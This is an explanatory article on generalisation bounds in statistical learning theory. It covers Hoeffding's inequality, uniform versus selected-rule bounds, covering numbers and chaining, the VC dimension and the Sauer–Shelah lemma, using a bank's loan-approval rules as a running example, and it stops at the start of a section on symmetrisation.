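# Uniform and pointwise generalisation bounds: guaranteeing every decision rule or only the one chosen

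## What does a generalisation bound promise, and for which decision?

A generalisation bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies how far conclusions from a finite set of data hold for new data. When someone picks a decision rule because it did well on the cases at hand, the bound limits how much worse the rule may do on new cases. Bounds differ in which rules they cover. Some cover a single rule named before the data arrived, some cover every rule that the chooser might have picked, and some cover only the rule the chooser did pick.

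A bank wants a rule for accepting or rejecting loan applicants. It has the records of n past applicants, called the *sample*, and knows who repaid because it lent to all of them. A *decision rule* takes an application and returns "accept" or "reject". A *loss* scores each answer, and here it is 1 if the rule accepts a defaulter or rejects someone who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. A bank that fears defaults more than lost customers could instead assign a loss of 1 to a default and 0.2 to a lost customer. Hoeffding's inequality below would still hold, since all it requires of the loss is that it lie between 0 and 1.

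A rule's *training error*, also called its empirical risk, is its average loss over the n records. Its *true risk* is its average loss over the distribution of applicants that the records came from. The bank cares about the true risk but cannot observe it. The *generalisation gap* is the true risk minus the training error. For example, a rule that errs on 12% of the records and on 20% of applicants overall has a gap of 8 percentage points.

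The bank also must decide which rules to consider, for instance all rules that accept an applicant whose income exceeds some multiple of their debts. This set is the *function class*. The obvious way to choose from it is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks a rule with the lowest training error. A different rule in the class may have the lowest true risk. The chosen rule's *excess risk* is its true risk minus the lowest true risk in the class.

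All this assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi state this assumption at the outset of *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. A recession that changes who defaults would violate it. Even when the assumption holds, the bank's records may be unrepresentative by chance, so a bound comes with a *failure probability* δ, the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the bound is false.

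### A rule named in advance

Suppose an experienced loan officer wrote down a rule f before anybody opened the records. Write R(f) for its true risk and R̂(f) for its training error. Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|R(f)-\hat R(f)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.69 and the margin is ±√(3.69/200) = ±0.136. If the officer's rule errs on 20 of the 100 records, the bank can estimate that the rule's true risk is between 6.4% and 33.6%. Intervals calculated this way miss the true risk at most 5% of the time. With 10,000 records the margin shrinks to ±0.0136. With a single record it is ±1.36, which is *vacuous* because risk always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound excludes no possible value.

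The reasoning is the same as for an opinion poll. Each record contributes one number between 0 and 1, the numbers are independent, their mean is R(f), and averages of many such numbers are seldom far from the mean. In the lecture notes *Learning Theory*, Domke points out that increasing accuracy takes far more data than increasing confidence. Ten times more accuracy takes a hundred times more data, because n is under a square root. Since δ is inside a logarithm, making it ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of records at a given margin. In the bank's case, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.005 takes about 62 more.

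Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it can be loose. For a rule with a true risk of 10%, the training error on 100 records is within about 0.06 of that risk about 95% of the time, which is less than half of Hoeffding's margin. But the inequality has the advantage that it does not depend on the rule's complexity. A one-line rule of thumb gets the same guarantee as a neural network with a billion parameters, provided that somebody fixed the rule before looking at the data.

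### Picking the best of 1,000 worthless rules

Banks seldom have such a rule. They choose one after looking at the records, and the inequality doesn't apply to a rule chosen that way. Suppose a vendor offers the bank 1,000 rules, each with a true risk of 50%, no better than a coin toss. The bank tries them on its 100 records and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

The number of errors a given rule makes behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so it is 35 or fewer with probability about 0.0018. If the rules err independently of one another, the probability that none of the 1,000 does so well is (1 − 0.0018)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.17. So with probability about 0.83 at least one worthless rule makes 35 errors or fewer, and ERM returns such a rule. The bank then sees a training error of at most 35%, adds Hoeffding's 0.136 and concludes that the true risk is at most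 48.6%, when it is 50%. The bound therefore fails with probability at least about 0.83, rather than the intended maximum of 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each of the 1,000 rules. Each rule has a small-probability set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is misleading. But these sets differ from rule to rule, so a bank choosing the rule with the lowest training error favours rules for which its own sample is unlucky. In Domke's illustration, each of 100 classifiers is badly misjudged on 1% of samples. If those unlucky samples never overlap, every sample is unlucky for one of the classifiers.

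The size of this effect depends on how similar the rules are. If the vendor's 1,000 rules were all copies of one rule, the probability that at least one would make 35 errors or fewer would fall from 0.83 to 0.0018. Domke suspects that such overlap partly explains why learning algorithms generalise better in practice than these bounds can prove. The opposite extreme is a class that contains every conceivable rule. Bousquet and colleagues observe that, for any sample, such a class includes a rule that is right on every recorded case and wrong on all others. That rule has a training error of 0 and, if no recorded case is likely to recur, a true risk of 1.

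Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed rule f, but this does not justify substituting for f a rule learned from the same sample. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains why this substitution fails. The learned rule is a function of the sample, so specifying the rule already fixes the sample and leaves no randomness for the inequality to apply to. The substitution would be valid with held-out data, meaning records that played no part in choosing the rule.

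The same records can sometimes be used to correct for the selection, but Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, give a case in which no calculation can do this. In a version for the bank with only ten records, the vendor offers 1,025 rules, of which one is flawless and the other 1,024 toss coins, and nobody knows which is which. With probability about 0.37, exactly one of the coin-tossers also gets all ten records right. The bank then cannot tell from the sample which of the two rules is flawless, and the one it adopts is as likely to have a true risk of 50% as of 0. Feldman and colleagues prove that no estimator of the selected rule's true performance can keep its mean squared error below 1/64 in all such cases. Their construction needs 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 rules for n records, so the number of rules has to grow exponentially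 with the number of records. A bank with 100 records and 1,025 rules would be in a far better position. Any guarantee for a chosen rule has to exclude situations like this one by an assumption about the class, the procedure or the distribution.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choices that involve no machine learning. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that happened to be too high. In their simplest example (quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*), three alternatives are all worth zero, and the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on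 average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks when one alternative really is better, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error had made the published figures too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of the chosen alternative by 0.54 on average; the article had given 0.22. At a separation of three standard deviations, the average overestimate is 0.07. The disappointment is therefore largest when the alternatives are nearly equal, which is also when the choice matters least. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing the alternatives.

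The effect also appears in finance, where an investor who computes the "optimal" portfolio from past returns invests heavily in the assets whose returns the data overstate. Michaud (1989) called this the error maximization effect of portfolio optimisation. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys and colleagues, 2017) treats this effect, the optimizer's curse and overfitting in machine learning as one phenomenon. The paper separates predicting the cost of a given decision from prescribing a decision, and the problem arises in prescribing.

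### Where "for every rule" stands

Four kinds of guarantee are in use, and they look almost alike when written out. Let F be the function class, f<sub>S</sub> the rule that a procedure returns on the sample S, and ε the margin. The probability in each line is over the draw of S.

*Fixed-rule bound:*

$$\text{for every } f\in F:\quad \Pr_S\big[\,R(f)-\hat R(f)\le \varepsilon(n,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

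*Uniform bound:*

$$\Pr_S\big[\,\text{for every } f\in F:\ R(f)-\hat R(f)\le \varepsilon(F,n,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

*Rule-specific bound:*

$$\Pr_S\big[\,\text{for every } f\in F:\ R(f)-\hat R(f)\le \varepsilon(f,n,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

*Selected-rule bound:*

$$\Pr_S\big[\,R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\le \varepsilon(n,\delta)\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Hoeffding's inequality is a fixed-rule bound, in which "for every f" comes outside the probability, so the samples on which the margin fails can differ from rule to rule. A uniform bound moves "for every f" inside, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the margin holds for all rules in F at once. The bank can then search F however it likes, because the margin holds for whichever rule it chooses. This margin is larger, and its size depends on the richness of F. The usual ways to compute it add up the failure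 probabilities of many rules (the union bound) or replace an infinite class with a finite grid of representatives (a covering number).

A rule-specific bound also has "for every f" inside the probability, and so it survives any search, but the margin varies with the rule. In the version of Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d(f)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

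where d(f) measures the complexity of the individual rule f. The bank would get a narrow margin if its search happened to end at a simple rule and a wide one if it ended at a contorted one. A uniform bound is the special case in which every rule gets the same margin.

A selected-rule bound drops "for every f" altogether and covers only the rule that one procedure returns. It can hold even if the training errors of all other rules in the class are wildly misleading. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define an algorithm's generalisation error as the smallest margin for which such a bound holds, and compare it with the smallest margin that holds for the whole class.

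Any uniform bound over F gives a selected-rule bound, with the same margin, for every procedure that chooses from F. The converse is false. If a bank ignores its records and always adopts rule number 17 of the vendor's 1,000, Hoeffding's margin of 0.136 holds for that rule, however the other 999 perform. This procedure learns nothing from the records. Whether procedures that do learn can have selected-rule margins much smaller than the uniform one is a harder question, and the answer depends on the problem.

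Writers use "pointwise" for different kinds of guarantee, so the position of "for every f" in the formula is a safer guide than the word itself. Some mean the fixed-rule kind. Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) has a "pointwise concentration result" for a given model, which a covering argument then turns into a uniform one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) uses "pointwise coverage" for a guarantee at each fixed decision, with the warning that it need not hold at the decision an optimiser picks from the same data. A survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), uses a clearer term for this kind, "individual guarantee". Li and Xu, by contrast, use "pointwise generalization" for the rule-specific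 kind, which is far stronger because it does hold at the rule the data select. People who loosely contrast "uniform" with "pointwise" may mean only the selected-rule kind, which covers the one decision actually chosen. In *Everywhere Learning* (2026), by Boero, Hounie and colleagues, the points are data points, and "pointwise constraints" require a single predictor to keep its loss below a threshold at practically every one of them.

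### A certificate and a learning guarantee

The bank could want two different things from a bound. One is a *certificate* for the rule it has adopted, an upper limit on that rule's true risk. It gets this by bounding the generalisation gap, the difference between the rule's true risk and its training error. The other is a *learning guarantee*, an assurance that its way of choosing a rule does nearly as well as the class allows. This means bounding the excess risk, the difference between the chosen rule's true risk and that of the best rule in the class. Bousquet and colleagues list these as separate types of result.

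A learning guarantee does not imply a certificate, nor does a certificate imply a learning guarantee. With the 1,000 worthless rules, the bank's choice has zero excess risk because no rule in the class is better than 50%, yet its training error is off by 15 points or more with probability 0.83. The learning guarantee therefore holds even when the certificate is false. Conversely, a bank that always adopts the same mediocre rule can certify it within Hoeffding's margin, even if the class contains much better rules. The bank can calculate a learning guarantee before collecting data and use it to decide how many records to collect, but it can calculate a certificate only afterwards, because the certificate includes the training error.

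For ERM a uniform bound delivers both. Let f<sub>S</sub> be the rule with the lowest training error and f* the one with the lowest true risk, and suppose the sample is one of those, with probability at least 1 − δ, on which true risk and training error differ by at most ε, in either direction, for every rule in the class. Then, as in Domke's proof,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(f_S) &\le \hat R(f_S)+\varepsilon && \text{(the uniform bound, at } f_S)\\
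&\le \hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon && \text{(no rule has a lower training error than } f_S)\\
&\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon && \text{(the uniform bound, at } f^*)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the certificate, and the last is the learning guarantee that the excess risk is at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05 and the bank's chosen rule errs on 20% of the records, its true risk is at most 25%, and no other rule in the class has a true risk more than 10 points lower. If the bank's software returns a rule whose training error is η above the minimum, the second line gains an extra η and the guarantee becomes 2ε + η.

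The first of the three lines needs the uniform bound because f<sub>S</sub> depends on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for the last line, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, because the distribution determines the best rule f* before anyone draws a record, even though nobody knows which rule it is. With 10,000 records and a 5% failure probability for that step, the one-sided form of the inequality replaces the second 0.05 with 0.012. The excess risk is then at most 0.062, with a failure probability no greater than the sum of those for the two steps. ERM therefore needs a uniform bound in one direction only, to limit how much better any rule in the class can look on the sample than it is.

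## How can one sample vouch for infinitely many decisions at once?

Hoeffding's margin failed for the best-looking of the vendor's 1,000 rules because each rule has its own unlucky samples. We can fix this by widening the margin until the unlucky samples of all the rules together have probability at most δ.

For one fixed rule, the probability of a gap larger than ε, in either direction, is at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So for N rules the probability that any gap exceeds ε is at most 2N e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for all N rules at once:

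$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This step from one rule to N is the *union bound*, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses to extend the law of large numbers from single functions to finitely many functions at once. With N = 1,000, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±0.23, against ±0.136 for one rule. If the vendor's best rule errs on 35 of the 100 records, the bank can now validly conclude only that its true risk is between 12% and 58%. The certificate would fail only if at least one of the worthless rules made 26 errors or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.0008.

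The margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, as Alon, Hanneke and colleagues note in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026). N and δ appear only in the ratio N/δ, so making the list ten times as long has the same effect as making the failure probability ten times smaller. At a margin of 0.136, either change requires about 62 more records. The bank therefore needs 288 records to get the same margin for 1,000 rules that 100 records give it for one. Much longer lists are also feasible. Suppose the bank has 20 yes-or-no checks, and each rule accepts the applicants who pass every check in some subset of the 20. This class, of a kind used in the slides *Uniform Convergence*, has 2<sup>20</sup> rules, just over a million, and the margin at 100 records is 0.30.

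The logarithm no longer keeps the margin small when the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of records. With n records and 2<sup>n</sup> rules, ln N is proportional to n, so the margin stays above 0.58 however many records the bank collects. Feldman and colleagues proved that no estimator succeeds on one such list, which had 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 rules.

### Representatives for an infinite class

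Most classes are infinite, so ln N is infinite too. The union bound also overestimates the chance of failure for nearly identical rules, because their margins tend to fail on the same samples, as the lecture *statistical learning theory II* points out. Applying the union bound to a finite set of representatives, each standing for the rules near it, solves both problems.

Suppose the bank's rule now returns a score between 0 and 1, forecasting the share of the loan that the applicant will repay. The loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the share actually repaid. We can then make "near" precise by defining the distance between two rules as the largest difference between their losses on any possible applicant (the *sup norm*). An *ε-cover* is a finite set of rules such that every rule in the class lies within ε of one of them. The *covering number* N(ε) is the size of the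 smallest ε-cover, and *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it to infinity when no finite cover exists. Its logarithm, ln N(ε), is the *metric entropy* of the class.

The proof, which Kakade gives in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, compares any rule f with its nearest representative g:

$$
\begin{aligned}
|R(f)-\hat R(f)| &\le |R(f)-R(g)|+|R(g)-\hat R(g)|+|\hat R(g)-\hat R(f)|\\
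&\le 2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{2n}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The losses of f and g differ by at most ε on every applicant, so their averages also differ by at most ε, both over the whole distribution and over the records. These two differences add up to the 2ε. The square-root term comes from applying the union bound to the N(ε) representatives, which do not depend on the data. The cover is used only in the proof, so the bank never has to list the representatives or find the one nearest to its own rule. A larger ε increases the 2ε term but requires fewer representatives, which reduces the square-root term, so one chooses the ε that minimises their sum.

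### Ten parameters

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of ten facts about the applicant, cut off at 0 and 1. The bank scales the facts so that they form a vector of length at most 1, and it considers only weight vectors of length at most 1. The rules then correspond to the points of a unit ball in ten dimensions. Moving the weights by a distance ε changes the score by at most ε. The loss is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by no more than the score does. An ε-cover of the ball therefore gives an ε-cover of the class.

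To count the representatives, put points into the ball one after another, each more than ε from all the others, until no further point fits. Every point of the ball is then within ε of one of them. Balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume in ten dimensions grows with the tenth power of the radius, so the volume bound in *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) gives

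$$N(\varepsilon)\le\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^{10}=\left(1+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}\le\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}\qquad(\varepsilon\le 1).$$

For ε = 0.01 this is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> representatives, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 57. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.02 + 0.055, or about 0.075, compared with 0.0136 for one fixed rule. A finer cover, with ε near 0.002, reduces the margin to 0.066. When the bank searches an infinite class, its margin is therefore about five times as large as for a single fixed rule.

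With p weights instead of ten, ln N(ε) is at most p ln(3/ε), so the margin grows roughly with the square root of p. At ε = 0.01, the margin for a rule with 1,000 weights is 0.55 on the same 10,000 records, and the bank would need about 940,000 records to bring it back to 0.075.

### Scores without a formula

Instead of limiting itself to weighted sums, the bank could require only that similar applicants get similar scores. It would describe each applicant by d numbers between 0 and 1 and allow every score function for which any two applicants' scores differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. These are the 1-Lipschitz functions of d variables.

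*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) constructs a cover for these score functions. It cuts the cube of possible applicants into cells of width about ε/√d and replaces each function with one that is constant on every cell and takes values only from a grid with spacing about ε. Because the original function cannot change quickly, the replacement's value on one cell leaves at most five possible values on the next. The number of representatives is thus at most 5 raised to the number of cells, so ln N(ε) grows like the number of cells, which is proportional to ε<sup>−d</sup>. With d = 10, halving ε multiplies the metric entropy by about 1,000, whereas in the ten-weight class it added 10 ln 2, or about 7.

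Ignoring constants, the margin is now ε + √(ε<sup>−d</sup>/n). The two terms are equal when ε<sup>(d+2)/2</sup> = n<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives a margin of order n<sup>−1/(d+2)</sup>. For d = 10 and a margin of 0.1, the bank would need around 10<sup>12</sup> records, which is more than the number of people who have ever lived.

### Chaining: covers at many scales

Part of that penalty comes from the proof. With a single cover, the union bound gives each representative its own margin, as if its gap were unrelated to its neighbours' gaps. But if the losses of two representatives differ by at most r on every applicant, their gaps typically differ by only about r/√n, because the difference is an average of n small independent numbers. *Chaining* uses this fact by approximating each rule with representatives from a series of finer and finer covers.

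Take covers with radii 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and let f<sub>k</sub> be the representative of f in the cover with radius 2<sup>−k</sup>. Write gap(f) for R(f) − R̂(f). Then

$$\text{gap}(f)=\text{gap}(f_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[\text{gap}(f_k)-\text{gap}(f_{k-1})\big]+\big[\text{gap}(f)-\text{gap}(f_m)\big].$$

In the proof in *Chaining and Covering*, f<sub>k</sub> and f<sub>k−1</sub> are both close to f, so they lie within 3 × 2<sup>−k</sup> of each other, and there are at most N(2<sup>−k</sup>)² such pairs. By the union bound, the largest change at step k is of order 2<sup>−k</sup>√(ln N(2<sup>−k</sup>)/n). The coarse steps are large, but there are few of them to control; the fine steps are numerous but tiny. Adding up the steps amounts to measuring the area under the curve √(ln N(ε)), and the result is *Dudley's entropy integral*, after the mathematician Richard Dudley:

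$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\Big]\;\le\; C\,\inf_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_\tau^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The left side is the worst gap in the class, averaged over samples. On the right, C is a constant that does not depend on the class, and τ is the radius at which the chain stops. A bound on the average is enough because replacing one record changes the worst gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the worst gap exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

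For Lipschitz functions of one variable, the area is finite even at τ = 0, and the margin is of order n<sup>−1/2</sup>, the same rate as for a single rule. Wei (2024) works out both versions in *Uniform LLN, VC Dimension and Applications*, and the single cover gives the slower rate n<sup>−1/3</sup>. With d > 2 variables, the curve rises so steeply near zero that the area becomes infinite, so the chain has to stop at some τ > 0. The two terms are then τ and n<sup>−1/2</sup>τ<sup>1−d/2</sup>, which are equal at τ = n<sup>−1/d</sup>, so the margin is of order n<sup>−1/d</sup>. The table shows how many records are needed for a margin of 0.1, up to constants.

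| Variables | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |

At d = 10, chaining cuts the requirement by a factor of a hundred, to ten billion. No proof can improve the rate, because some function in the class has a gap of that order. *Statistical optimal transport* gives one example, the distance to the nearest sample point. In the bank's case, suppose that every borrower repays in full, and consider the rule whose score is 1 minus the distance to the nearest applicant on record (or 0 if that is negative). This rule satisfies the similarity requirement and is right on all the records, but on a new applicant it is wrong by the distance to the nearest record. If applicants are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, this distance averages at least about 0.87n<sup>−1/10</sup>, which is still above 0.1 with two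 billion records. ERM need not return this rule, since a constant score of 1 fits the records equally well and has a true risk of 0, but a uniform bound has to hold for both rules.

Chaining improves the rate, but its constants can outweigh the improvement. In the ten-weight class, it removes a factor of √(ln n) from the margin. The version with explicit constants that Alon and colleagues quote gives about 0.9 at 10,000 records, where the single cover gave 0.066. That version bounds Rademacher complexity, a related measure that one doubles to get the worst gap. With those constants, no realistic sample is large enough for chaining to give a smaller margin than the single cover on that class.

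The constant multiplying the stopping radius also matters, because some classes have finite covers only above a certain radius, and more data does not shrink that term. The constant is 4 in the version with explicit constants. Alon and colleagues lower it to 1, the smallest possible value, by choosing the covers jointly so that successive representatives of a rule are close together.

### What the restriction has to achieve

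A finite cover always depends on some restriction of the class. For weighted sums, the bank limited both the number of weights and the length of the weight vector. The length limit can be generous, because allowing vectors 1,000 times as long raises the margin in the example only from 0.075 to about 0.10. But some limit is necessary, because with unlimited weights the score can jump from 0 to 1 arbitrarily sharply, and no finite cover exists at small ε. Similarly, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) bounds the covering numbers of neural networks by assuming that the weights stay within a fixed bounded set.

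The Lipschitz class has no parameters to count. Instead, it limits how steep a rule can be. Requiring more smoothness greatly reduces the number of records needed. With bounds on the first s derivatives, ln N(ε) grows like ε<sup>−d/s</sup>, and the chain stops at n<sup>−s/d</sup> when d is above 2s, in line with the cut-off in *The Rate of Convergence of Empirical (p,q)-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026). With ten variables and s = 2, a margin of 0.1 takes around 100,000 records, compared with ten billion for the Lipschitz class. But by requiring more smoothness, the bank may exclude the best rules along with the troublesome ones, and the learning guarantee compares its choice only with the rules that remain.

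If the bank allows every possible score function, the method gives no useful bound. With infinitely many possible applicants, there are infinitely many ways to assign scores of 0 and 1, and any two of them differ by 1 on at least one applicant. A representative can be less than ½ away from at most one of them, so N(ε) is infinite for every ε below ½. At ε = ½, the constant score ½ covers the whole class, but then 2ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

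### Yes-or-no rules

The same thing happens to the bank's original rules, which accept an applicant whose income exceeds c times their debts. The rules with c = 3 and c = 3.01 give opposite answers for an applicant whose income is 3.005 times their debts, so one has loss 1 and the other loss 0. Wei shows that any two different thresholds, however close, are at distance 1 in the sup norm. So this class has no useful finite cover either, even though it has only one parameter.

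Yet this class is easy to learn. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933 guarantees that a large enough sample accurately estimates the share of cases below c for all values of c at once. The problem is the distance measure, which counts a disagreement about one conceivable applicant as heavily as a disagreement about everyone. Few real applicants have ratios between 3 and 3.01, so the rules with those two cutoffs are close *on average*.

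Two rules can be close on average over the distribution but still differ often on a sample, because the sample might happen to contain many applicants from the narrow band where they disagree. The proof in *Uniform Convergence* therefore uses a *bracketing cover*, whose representatives have loss 0 throughout the band and so never have a higher loss than the rules they represent. For a threshold on a single evenly distributed variable, about 1/ε representatives are enough. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the excess risk of ERM is then at most about 0.05.

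Bracketing does not give good bounds for classification in general, and *Empirical Covering Number Bounds* (Szepesvári and Chandak, 2023) replaces it with covers based on average distance over the sample points. The representatives now depend on the sample, so the proof needs an extra step before the union bound applies. In return, only the rules' behaviour on finitely many points matters. On n records, for example, the infinitely many thresholds produce at most n + 1 different lists of answers.

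## What does the VC dimension measure, and why must the class be restricted?

Any two income-to-debt thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring ratios accept the same applicants on record, which is why the thresholds produce so few lists of answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) built a general theory on counting such lists in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They had drafted the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968, and they gave the proofs in the 1971 paper.

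A *labelling* of n points is a list of accept-or-reject answers, one for each point. The *growth function* Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any n points. It never exceeds 2<sup>n</sup>, the number of possible labellings. The table gives Π(n) for four classes. An interval rule accepts applicants whose income-to-debt ratio lies between two cutoffs. A line rule accepts applicants who fall on one side of a straight line when plotted by income and debts.

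| Points | Thresholds | Intervals | Lines in the plane | Every conceivable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 9,902 | 10<sup>30</sup> |

A class *shatters* a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can accept or reject any single applicant, but they cannot accept one applicant and reject another with a higher ratio. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one.

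Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they shatter any three points that are not on one line, but no set of four. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* covers four points in two cases. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. With p facts about each applicant instead of two, the same kind of rule has VC dimension p + 1.

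In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients in the rule, but the two can differ. The rules that accept an applicant with debt ratio x if sin(θx) is positive have one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. They can produce any labelling of any number of applicants with ratios 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The required θ is π plus 2<sup>i</sup>π for each applicant to be rejected, where 1/2<sup>i</sup> is that applicant's ratio. For instance, θ = π + 4π = 5π rejects only the second of three applicants, because the sines of 5π/2, 5π/4 and 5π/8 are positive, negative and positive. This method works for any number of applicants because there is no limit on the number of digits in θ. If a computer stores θ in 32 bits, there are only 2<sup>32</sup> rules and the VC dimension is at most 32.

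That limit applies to any finite class. Shattering d points takes at least 2<sup>d</sup> rules, so a class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log<sub>2</sub> N. The class built from 20 yes-or-no checks reaches this limit. Its 2<sup>20</sup> rules shatter 20 applicants who each fail only one check, a different one for each applicant, because the bank can reject any subset of them by requiring the checks they fail. By contrast, a class of a million thresholds has a VC dimension of 1.

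### From exponential to polynomial

In each column of the table, the count equals 2<sup>n</sup> until n passes the VC dimension, and then falls further and further behind. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* says that this always happens. If the VC dimension is d, then

$$\Pi(n)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}\;\le\;\left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^{d}\qquad(n\ge d).$$

For d = 10 and n = 100, the sum is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>30</sup> possible labellings. A growth function is therefore either 2<sup>n</sup> for every n or at most a polynomial in n.

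The proof removes one point at a time. Deleting the last point's label from every labelling that the class produces on n points leaves shortened labellings of n − 1 points. Each shortened labelling comes from either one original or two that differed only on the last point. The number of distinct shortened labellings is at most what a class of VC dimension d can produce on n − 1 points. Those that came from two originals cannot shatter any d points, because the class would then shatter those points together with the last one, d + 1 in total. There are therefore at most as many of them as VC dimension d − 1 allows on n − 1 points. The two counts add up to the number of labellings on n points, and by Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, their limits add up to the sum in the lemma.

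If the bank could treat each labelling as one rule, the logarithm in the union bound would be at most d ln(en/d), which grows slowly enough that the margin shrinks to zero as n increases. If the class shattered sets of every size, the logarithm would be n ln 2 and the margin would not shrink to zero.

### An imaginary second sample

The bank cannot yet treat each labelling as one rule, because two rules that agree on all its records may still have different true risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by comparing the training error with the error on a hypothetical second sample of n applicants. The proof has three steps.

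Suppose that some rule's training error on the real sample differs from its true risk by more than ε. That rule is fixed before anyone draws the imaginary sample, so if n is at least 2/ε², its error on the imaginary sample is within ε/2 of its true risk with probability at least ½. If it is, the rule's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some rule's training error differs from its true risk by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some rule's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

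We pool the 2n applicants, shuffle them and deal them into two equal halves. The applicants are independent draws from the same distribution, so shuffling does not change any probability. Once the pool is fixed, only the deal is random. For example, a rule that errs on 4,000 out of 20,000 applicants will make about 2,000 errors in each half, with a standard deviation of about 28. For any one labelling of the pool, the probability that the error rates in the two halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2e<sup>−nε²/8</sup>.

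The last step is the union bound. Two rules that give the same answers on the whole pool make the same errors in both halves, however the applicants are dealt, so the bound has to cover at most Π(2n) cases. Together, the steps give

$$\Pr\Big[\text{some } f\in F \text{ has } |R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big]\;\le\;4\,\Pi(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

For thresholds, Π(2n) is 2n + 1. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% probability that every income-to-debt threshold has a training error within 0.107 of its true risk, even though the class has no useful finite cover in the sup norm. For one fixed rule, the margin is 0.0136.

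### How well can the class fit coin tosses?

A variant of the shuffle gives a sharper measure of the class. Pair each real record with an imaginary one and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. A swap only reverses the sign of the difference between the two losses. Averaging over the coin tosses, a step known as *symmetrisation*, gives

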